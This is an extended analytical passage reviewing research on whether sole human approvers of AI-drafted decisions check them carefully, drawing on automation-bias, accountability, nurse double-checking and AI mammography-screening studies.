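A sole approver given one draft termination letter can accept or reject it, like the overseer given one available action. Those overseers rejected the action in only about 3 percent of decisions, but rejecting it could not save the drone. An official who rejects a termination letter keeps a payment going, which may be the right result. Because rejection is a real option for the official, he or she may feel more responsible than those overseers did.

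In practice, stopping a benefit payment and continuing it are rarely equally easy for the approver. An AI that drafts only the termination letter supplies reasons for stopping the payment, and an approver who disagrees has to assemble the case for continuing it. An agency could instead have the AI prepare a letter for each decision, with supporting evidence, so that the approver has to choose between them.

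The drone experiment can't show whether that would catch more errors, because the AI never ruled out the correct action in the scored rounds. People choosing between two actions were also no more accurate than people choosing among six.

### When people trust the machine too little

In some recent experiments, people gave a machine's work too little weight, whereas the deference prediction is based on the assumption that they give it too much. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid about 1,500 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the statements rated 80 percent likely to be true were in fact true.

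Participants classified 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, which gave no guidance, participants did better than the AI and were right 62 percent of the time. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often.

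Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50 percent likely to be true. In a second experiment with about 2,000 people, showing the AI's estimates reduced the share of statements for which people consulted an outside source from 69 to 63 percent. Their accuracy still rose, from 68.9 to 72.3 percent.

People gathered less information of their own when they had the AI's estimate, yet they failed to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues explain this mainly by overconfidence, as people gave too much weight to the information they had gathered themselves. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true.

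A simple model shows how this produces mistakes. Suppose a person starts with even odds, sees an AI estimate *x* and has private evidence that, taken alone, would justify an estimate *s*. The person's final estimate *p* then follows

odds(*p*) = odds(*x*)ᵇ × odds(*s*)ᶜ,

where *b* is the weight on the AI's estimate and *c* is the weight on the person's own evidence. If the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.8 and *c* at 1.6 for their fact-checkers. In earlier work with radiologists, Agarwal and other co-authors had estimated 0.26 and 0.87.

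If the AI rates a statement 80 percent likely to be true and the person's own evidence suggests 30 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 7, and multiplying them gives a correct estimate of 63 percent. A person with the fact-checkers' weights would arrive at 44 percent, and one with the radiologists' weights at 41 percent, so both would call the statement false. The fact-checker goes wrong mostly by trusting their own evidence too much, and the radiologist by largely ignoring the AI.

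The remedies would differ too, because fact-checkers need to learn how often their own judgments are wrong, while radiologists need evidence that the AI is often right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. If so, experienced caseworkers may behave more like the radiologists, though neither group was approving government decisions.

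The fact-checking results also suggest that an agency may lose accuracy by sending every case to a human. Accuracy was 74.9 percent when the AI decided the cases where its estimate was far from 50 percent and people decided the rest with its help, compared with 72.3 percent when people decided every case with the AI's help. Hiding the AI's estimate in the cases left to people made almost no difference to accuracy.

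A welfare agency shouldn't copy this arrangement based on these figures. Total accuracy treats a wrongful termination and a wrongful payment as equally bad, and a recipient may have a right to a human decision, an issue that doesn't arise with Wikipedia statements. Participants also learned after each statement whether they had been right, which approvers seldom do. On the other hand, the AI was GPT-4o without internet access, which is far weaker than current systems. People could probably improve on a stronger system's answers less often.

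Whether people form their own answer before seeing advice may also affect how much they defer to it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rate of automation bias was 3.9 percent among cadets and 9.0 percent among the public.

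Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may have made the cadets better at judging when to trust it. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is close to guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice.

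A sole approver usually sees the machine's answer first. The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them something to compare it with and perhaps a reason to resist it. An agency could reproduce this by asking the approver for a finding before showing them the draft. The approver would then have to read the file, and the agency would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

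In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study consisted of four small design workshops, and its published findings describe how people approached the work, not how many grading errors they caught. Still, the findings suggest that an official who used to do the work personally may need to know which parts of the AI's version to check.

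### Correcting an AI's draft

People can let errors through simply because disagreeing with a draft takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures.

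Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than people who favoured it. Since everyone reviewed AI suggestions, Beck and colleagues could not measure how people would have done without them. Agencies can still use their result to make a fairly easy improvement, which is to let an approver send back a suspect draft without first having to write the replacement.

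Errors in a fluent letter can be harder to find than a wrong emission figure, which is easy to compare with the table it came from. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct each faulty draft adequately, and physicians sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

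The physicians' task is closer to a sole approver's job than watching gauges is, because each physician received finished text and was the last person to check it before it reached the patient. The experiment also supports the deference prediction, though less firmly than the error rates suggest, because it had no comparison group writing replies from scratch, and physicians who write their own replies make mistakes too.

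Clinicians using similar tools at work often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports 19.4 percent overall use of the drafts, based on computer logs from 75 health professionals in New York. The system also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered, so distrust may not be the main reason for the low use. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low use across several pilot projects, where clinicians edited nearly every draft they did send.

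Clinicians can use few drafts and still miss errors in the ones they use. They can delete a draft they dislike and write their own reply, so the drafts they keep are the ones that looked good at first glance, and these may well get the least scrutiny. A sole approver may have less freedom than a clinician to start again, particularly if the agency has cut the staff who used to write the letters.

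Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people checked notes produced by speech-recognition software. Speech-recognition errors are often easier to notice because they leave a word that makes no sense in its sentence. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. An approver can read every line of a termination letter without realising that the AI failed to mention a medical certificate.

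Finding that kind of fault means going back to the file, which can take as long as the draft saved. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with physicians' real ones, using a collection of 146,000 conversations with patients, and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing their own (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). An agency that sets staffing by assuming that checking is much quicker than writing may leave its approvers with time to read only the draft, not the file.

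## Testing whether assigning full responsibility changes the checking

People in the control-room experiments checked more when they worked alone, but responsibility may not have been the reason. They also had no partner who might do the check for them. A better test keeps the machine and the number of people the same and varies only what each person expects to answer for.

Most experiments of this kind vary *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's actions to somebody. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes this from responsibility, an obligation that holds whether or not anyone asks about it. An agency's rules can make one official responsible for every termination letter even if nobody ever asks that official to explain one.

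### Students who expected to answer for their work

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affected students using an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. They made some students accountable for the accuracy of their decisions and others for their overall performance. Both kinds of accountability reduced omission and commission errors. Because the experimenters imposed the accountability, this is the best evidence for the link between responsibility and checking that the undiluted-responsibility prediction depends on.

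Wilkins found only one other published experiment on accountability in work with automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates do a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. This is consistent with accountable students relying less on a poor aid. But if the students were split evenly, each of the four groups had only 13, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference among the accountable students.

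According to Wilkins, a researcher was present as an authority figure in both experiments, so Wilkins then tested accountability without one. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their play afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in the scores that they and the automated partner earned. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of felt accountability. Accountability may therefore change people's behaviour without changing their feelings enough for a questionnaire to detect. However, the comparison may overstate the effect of accountability, because people who think nobody is recording their results may care less than usual.

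Simply telling people that checking is their duty seems to have less effect. It did not reliably reduce errors in Skitka's experiment with solo operators and crews, where the instructions did not mention having to justify decisions to anyone.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

In an earlier experiment led by Mosier, professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. Here, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

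The correlation can't establish that feeling accountable makes pilots check more, because the researchers did not decide which pilots would feel accountable. The feeling may have followed from the behaviour, as with the students who told Skitka that they had off-loaded responsibility. Or a third characteristic, such as conscientiousness or a bad experience with an autopilot, may have produced both. In that case, an airline that made its other pilots feel accountable would see no improvement in their checking. The same problem applies to nurses' reports that they feel more accountable when they check medicines alone.

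These pilots' accounts may also be unreliable because, when describing how they had made their decisions, they tended to remember seeing cues they expected but that had not been there. If they misremembered what was on the display, they may also have misremembered how they felt while looking at it.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. It comes from the same research group and probably overlaps with the experiments above, so it adds little independent support.

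Imposed accountability plausibly worked on students and not on pilots because the pilots were already accountable. An airline pilot expects an investigation after any serious mistake, so a researcher's instruction adds little, whereas a student in a simulator starts with almost nothing at stake. If this is right, an official whose job already includes signing termination letters is more like the pilot, and adding a sentence about responsibility to the rules will have a small effect. But a non-significant result in one experiment doesn't rule out an effect on pilots, and the comparison between students and pilots was not randomised.

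### Physicians with different shares of responsibility

Liu and Wu directly tested how statements of responsibility affect physicians using AI. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 96 licensed physicians in China each diagnosed five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. They gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each case, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. They could revise their answer only if the two diagnoses disagreed.

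Each of the four groups had 24 physicians. The control group received no statement about responsibility. The *full responsibility* group read that the physician bore all the responsibility, and the *equal responsibility* group read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. Physicians in the *dynamic responsibility* group received the cue about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

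| Group | Correct final diagnoses, out of 240 | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 142 | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 143 | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 119 | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 172 | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians told that they bore full responsibility made one more correct diagnosis in 240 than the control group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 percentage points worse to about 10 points better, so the experiment rules out a large benefit, but there could still be a smaller one that is useful.

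Full responsibility looks better when compared with equal responsibility, with accuracy 10 percentage points higher (*p* = .047, just under the conventional threshold). Based on the reported averages and spreads, the confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 20 points. Liu and Wu made six such comparisons among the four groups, and the usual correction for this lowers the threshold to about .008. This result falls well short of that standard, but all three comparisons in which the dynamic group did better still meet it.

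The stronger evidence against sharing responsibility comes from the physicians' confidence ratings. Liu and Wu converted these to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far they were from the physicians' actual accuracy. The gap was about twice as large under equal responsibility as under full responsibility (*p* < .001). A physician or an approver who is wrong but confident has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

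Equal responsibility may therefore have made physicians less accurate, while full responsibility did not change their accuracy. This would make sense if physicians in the control group already assumed they were responsible for the diagnosis, as the pilots probably did. Being told they were fully responsible would then not have changed what physicians believed, but being told that a software company held half the responsibility would have. This remains a guess, because the equal group's accuracy was not significantly lower than the control group's (*p* = .07).

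The accuracy of the physicians' first diagnoses did not differ significantly between the groups, so the final differences came mainly from what physicians did when the AI disagreed with them. The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at about the same rate, and more often than the other groups, but the dynamic group finished with 53 more correct answers than the equal group. Its members seem to have been better at recognising when the AI was right. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from scrutiny and how much from following good advice.

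Liu and Wu attribute the dynamic group's results to reminding people of their responsibility at the moment of conflict. But the full and equal groups also saw a prompt about responsibility during each case, so the wording may have mattered as well as the timing. Liu and Wu also acknowledge that the reminder could become less effective once people have seen it hundreds of times.

Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, so these results don't establish that it played a part. They asked how far physicians credited the diagnoses to themselves, and the dynamic group claimed less credit than the control and full-responsibility groups. If claiming credit goes along with feeling responsible, the dynamic group, which was the most accurate, felt less responsible than the others, the opposite of the undiluted-responsibility prediction. But credit for a diagnosis is different from responsibility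 for a mistake, and people may readily share one and not the other.

The physicians also knew which arrangement they were working under, and some may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. Liu and Wu preregistered their plan before collecting data but entered the experiment in a trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low and made an exception to the usual rule, but warned readers that late registration does not stop researchers from changing their outcome measures.

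The group sizes are also slightly odd. Liu and Wu describe simple randomisation, in which each physician is assigned independently, and they excluded nine of 105 physicians for failing attention checks. The remaining 96 would then fall into four groups of exactly 24 only about once in a thousand times. Perhaps the platform balanced the groups or replaced the excluded physicians, which would do no harm.

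The equal group shared responsibility with developers who never saw the case and could not have caught a mistake in it, whereas a supervisor in a chain of officials can see the case and catch mistakes. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of telling an approver that the vendor is half responsible for the AI's errors, which an agency might do through its contract, but not about the effect of keeping or removing a colleague.

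The dynamic arrangement also depended on the physician giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A sole approver who starts from a finished letter has no earlier answer for the computer to compare with the draft, so no disagreement can trigger the reminder. No arrangement in the experiment could correct a case in which the physician and the AI had made the same mistake, because neither diagnosis was checked again.

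### Who will ask, and when

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* adds, from Tetlock's work, that people must also believe their audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

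An earlier experiment shows why the timing and the audience matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and others wrote them down afterwards.

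The results supported three predictions. People who knew their audience's views shifted their own views towards them. People who did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position thought in more complex ways and considered objections to their own view. People who had already committed to a position concentrated on defending it.

An approver could respond in any of these ways, depending on the situation. If the approver knows that their manager wants the backlog cleared, signing is the easiest decision to justify. If an auditor might pick any file, and might object to either a wrongful termination or a wrongful payment, the approver has a reason to look for both kinds of error. Asking the approver to explain a decision after the letter has gone out can't improve that decision and mostly encourages the approver to defend it.

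Approvers also decide the same kind of case repeatedly. Someone who has signed forty letters based on the same reading of a rule can't easily refuse the forty-first without casting doubt on the others. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. If an agency threatens to dismiss approvers for past errors, they may defend those errors.

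Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that in most organisations the people at the bottom are accountable to the people at the top. An approver usually has a fair idea of what those people want. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

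The people an approver answers to may well prefer the machine's answer. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that managers who must answer to others may weigh an algorithm's advice partly by how much those others would value it. Suppose a department has spent heavily on an AI system and publicised its accuracy. An approver who wrongly follows the system can cite it in their defence, but one who wrongly overrules it cannot. More accountability would then lead approvers to defer more to the system, even though they felt no less responsible.

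An agency could ask approvers to justify how they reached each decision, instead of judging them by whether it was right. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Judging people by results can punish them for outcomes they could not control and tempts them to manipulate the score. Judging them by their procedure avoids these problems but can become a ritual for satisfying superiors. An approver could record that the payslips were "reviewed" without thinking about them, much as people in the circuit-board experiment uncovered the defects but failed to notice them.

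Having to explain one's reasoning also doesn't necessarily improve it. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, participants had to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. This made them less confident but didn't change their accuracy or how they reached their answers. No machine advised them, so the study provides little evidence about deference, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a "reasons for approval" box will lead to better approvals.

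### Refusing more without judging better

A rise in refusals after an agency declares its approver fully responsible does not necessarily mean the approver is checking more closely. Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence they demand before acting. Accountability can change how much evidence they demand without changing that ability.

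Suppose an approver forms a degree of suspicion about each draft. For sound drafts, suspicion follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty drafts the mean is *d*, which measures how well the approver distinguishes the two. The approver refuses any draft whose suspicion exceeds a threshold *c*. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

share of faulty drafts refused = Φ(*d* − *c*)

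share of sound drafts refused = Φ(−*c*).

With *d* = 1 and *c* = 1, the approver refuses 50 percent of faulty drafts and 16 percent of sound ones. Suppose a new rule makes the approver nervous and *c* falls to 0.5. The approver then refuses 69 percent of faulty drafts and 31 percent of sound ones. In a batch of 100 drafts with 10 faulty ones, refusals rise from about 19 to about 35, but only about two of the extra refusals stop a faulty draft.

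If the approver instead checks better by opening the file, and *d* rises to 1.5 while *c* stays at 1, the approver catches the same 69 percent of faults but still refuses only 16 percent of sound drafts. The agency cannot tell a more careful approver from a more frightened one by counting refusals alone. It also has to know how many of the refused drafts were sound.

Nervous refusals may still be worthwhile when a wrongful termination would leave someone without food. They become harder to justify as the AI improves, because a larger share of what the approver refuses will be correct. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that people working with systems much better than themselves may correctly feel that they contribute little, and may then interfere more than they should. Their managers may overestimate that contribution and blame them for errors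 that followed from reasonable trust in the system.

A rule that "the approver bears full responsibility" will therefore probably settle whom the agency questions after a mistake, and may stop approvers from assuming that the vendor shares the responsibility. It may also make some approvers refuse more often. The experiments give little reason to expect that the rule alone will lead professionals to find more faults. Students improved when they expected to answer for their work, so an agency that wants the same improvement would also need someone who reads a sample of the decisions, cares whether they are right, and has not already shown which answer they want.

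## Reading the evidence from hospitals

Some hospitals have removed a second checker and measured what happened. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, while others allow *single checking*, in which one nurse checks alone. Moving to single checking resembles replacing a chain of officials with a lone official, because the same nurse prepares and checks the medicine. Breast-screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and some have tested AI as a substitute for part of that work, which adds a machine to the comparison.

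### Whether nurses feel more accountable alone

Nurses' survey answers fit the undiluted-responsibility prediction. *Nurses' attitudes to single checking medications* (2007) surveyed nurses at a hospital before the hospital introduced single checking and again 18 months afterwards. Some had strongly opposed the change, but by the second survey nurses welcomed it, felt more confident using it and thought it made them more accountable for the medicines they gave.

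The hospital revised its medicines policy, wrote a manual, held training sessions of one to two hours, assessed nurses' competence and ran a pilot before extending single checking to the whole hospital. The training and the assessment could each have made nurses more conscious of their duties. To separate those effects from the effect of working alone, the researchers would have needed a second hospital that gave the same training and kept double checks. Some opponents of single checking may also have left during the 18 months, and nurses who were glad they no longer had to find a colleague may have credited the new system with other benefits too.

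A later survey covered 299 registered nurses at a teaching hospital in Victoria, Australia, where single checking had been normal for over a decade. They also reported greater accountability and said they were more likely to follow procedures when they checked alone. However, their views varied with job and experience, and they all worked under the same system.

"Accountable" is an ambiguous word in a questionnaire. A nurse who agrees that single checking makes her more accountable may mean that she feels more responsible for the patient's safety, or only that the hospital will know whom to blame. A survey of attitudes also can't show whether nurses who feel more accountable catch more errors.

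### What happened to the errors

Early comparisons of error rates were inconclusive. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double checking and 2.98 under single checking. Its authors questioned whether the difference was clinically important. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a Victorian hospital that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four errors in seven months of single checking and five in the same months of the year before. With numbers this small, reported errors would have had to triple, from five to 15, for the change to be statistically significant on a standard test.

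The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. Its main evidence is two studies that Westbrook led. In the first, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared what the child received with the medical record. The reviewer counted as an error any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. Doses that required a double check had about 72 errors per 100 doses.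 Many were presumably minor, but the figure suggests that an agency might learn little by counting only the mistakes its staff report.

For 3,563 of the doses, hospital policy required an independent double check, in which neither nurse could tell the other what to expect. The policy explained this step by step and included a flow chart. Nurses did an independent check on 36 of these doses, or 1 percent. On another 3,296, they did what researchers call a *primed* check, in which one nurse gave the other some of the information to be checked, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

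The primed checks had no detectable benefit. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. A moderate benefit remains possible. The comparison group was also small and unusual, because it consisted of the 231 doses for which nurses had skipped the required double check.

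Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. Policy let one nurse check the other 1,577 doses alone, but nurses brought in a colleague for 416 of them. Those 416 had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a second check, so some may have asked because they were unsure. A colleague who knows what looks doubtful may check more carefully than one doing a routine check. But the researchers could not adjust for whatever made a nurse doubt a particular dose, and nurses who seek a second opinion may be more careful anyway.

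The 36 independent checks may be the study's most important number for an agency. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a record of two people completing a check doesn't establish that both of them checked. A benefits office with two signatures on every termination letter may have been getting little more than one person's scrutiny. If so, removing the supervisor would reduce scrutiny by less than the written procedure implies.

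### Making the second check independent

Nurses in Sydney hardly ever checked independently, so that study could not show whether independent checks work. Westbrook's second study, a randomised simulation trial published in March 2026, tested them. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations with planted errors. Each pair worked under both systems, in random order.

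| | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Overall, 22 of every 100 planted errors went undetected under independent double checking, compared with 34 under single checking. Removing a third of the undetected errors is a substantial benefit if hospitals can achieve it, although Westbrook calls double checking a low-value practice. Independent double checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and nurses said they could not do it on busy wards. The trial supports the idea that a properly independent second person helps, but the Sydney observations suggest that requiring independence may not produce it.

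The gain came from the experienced nurses, who caught 26 percent more errors with an independent double check after adjustment (confidence interval 11 to 44 percent). The drop among early-career nurses was small enough to be due to chance.

Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. This is social loafing, and it fits the behavioural half of the undiluted-responsibility prediction. Loafing by the first checker does not fully explain the pairs' poor results, though. If these nurses caught 73 percent of errors alone, the same comparison implies that they caught about 58 percent as first checkers. Two people who each caught 58 percent independently would together catch 82 percent, but the pairs in the trial caught only 67 percent. On these figures, the second nurse found only about one in five of the errors that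 the first had missed. The second nurse may have made even less effort than the first, or both may have tended to miss the same errors. Pairs of experienced nurses caught 82.5 percent, much closer to the 86 percent that their solo rate predicts for independent checking.

Experienced nurses working alone had the lowest detection rate. An agency that appoints its most senior official as sole approver might expect the opposite. The trial can't explain this result, but it gives the agency a reason to test the official before relying on seniority.

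*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found that two nurses did better than one. The trial assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checking in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs identified errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checking. Four of those 22 pairs double-checked anyway, which may have narrowed the gap. Most nurses in both groups still missed the errors. In some double-checking pairs, the second nurse undermined the check by wrongly reassuring a first nurse who had raised a concern, or by hurrying them along.

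An American paediatric intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Westbrook cites a 2024 study in which Leah Konwinski and colleagues followed outcomes for 4,417 children at the unit over 40 months and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. If the unit's double checks had mostly been primed, like those in Sydney, it gave up little by ending them, and the results would be weak evidence about the value of a second nurse who checks independently.

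### AI in breast screening

In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers changed both the number of human readers and the information they received. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design and first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read it without AI, and the second could see the first one's verdict. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read the image.

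| AI risk score | Human readers | What the AI showed them | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two, the second seeing the first's verdict | Score and marks on suspicious areas | 2,875 | 208 |

The AI failed to score another 306 mammograms, which went through ordinary double reading. When the AI's marks were available, radiologists read the image first without them and then with them, though they could see the risk score throughout. The researchers told them to recall women in the highest 1 percent of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

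In MASAI, AI replaced the second radiologist only for mammograms it did not rate high-risk. A single radiologist read 92 percent of the mammograms in the AI group, but these contained only 15 percent of the cancers found. The other 85 percent were in mammograms that two radiologists read, knowing that the AI had rated them high-risk. An agency copying this design would let one official approve the termination letters that a well-tested system rated safe and keep two officials for the risky ones.

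The main test was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success in advance as a rate no more than 20 percent higher than under ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met the standard but did not produce significantly fewer interval cancers.

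Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it (*p* = .031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

### Why better screening needn't mean better checking

Replacing half of the human readings with AI without detecting fewer cancers is a strong result for patients, but it doesn't show that radiologists examined images more closely when they worked alone. The AI may have been better than the reader it replaced. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, while clearing slightly fewer healthy women. AuntMinnie,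 a radiology news site, reports that in a Stockholm study led by Karin Dembrower, AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists.

Simple arithmetic shows how little human checking a good result may require. Suppose the AI flags a share *a* of cancers, radiologists act on all of these, and they catch a share *r* of the cancers that the AI misses. The combined detection rate is

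*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

If the AI flags a hypothetical 75 percent of cancers, radiologists need to catch only 22 percent of the rest to reach MASAI's 80.5 percent. The cancers that AI misses may be harder to see than most. Still, the total would look excellent even if radiologists found fewer than a quarter of the cancers that only they could catch.

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an image was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. A radiologist who was quicker to clear a mammogram with a score of 2 was doing roughly what the researchers intended.

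They also concluded from the unchanged false-alarm rate that the AI had not introduced harmful automation bias. But that rate can show only whether radiologists follow the AI's mistaken warnings, not whether they overlook cancers the AI missed. The later figures for interval cancers do include missed cancers, but only in total, so extra cancers detected by the AI could hide a decline in the radiologists' own reading.

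Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists without a second reader would become anxious and send more cases to consensus meetings, but the rate of referral did not change. This is some evidence that sole readers do not feel so burdened that they refuse to decide. However, a low AI score may have reassured them, and the trial did not measure how responsible they felt.

### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

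To find out what the human contributes, researchers have to look separately at cases in which the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The researchers made the suggestions right for the first ten mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

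| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected radiologists. They were working in their own field and looking at the original evidence, yet even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Dratsch and colleagues also had no group reading without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes radiologists would have made on their own.

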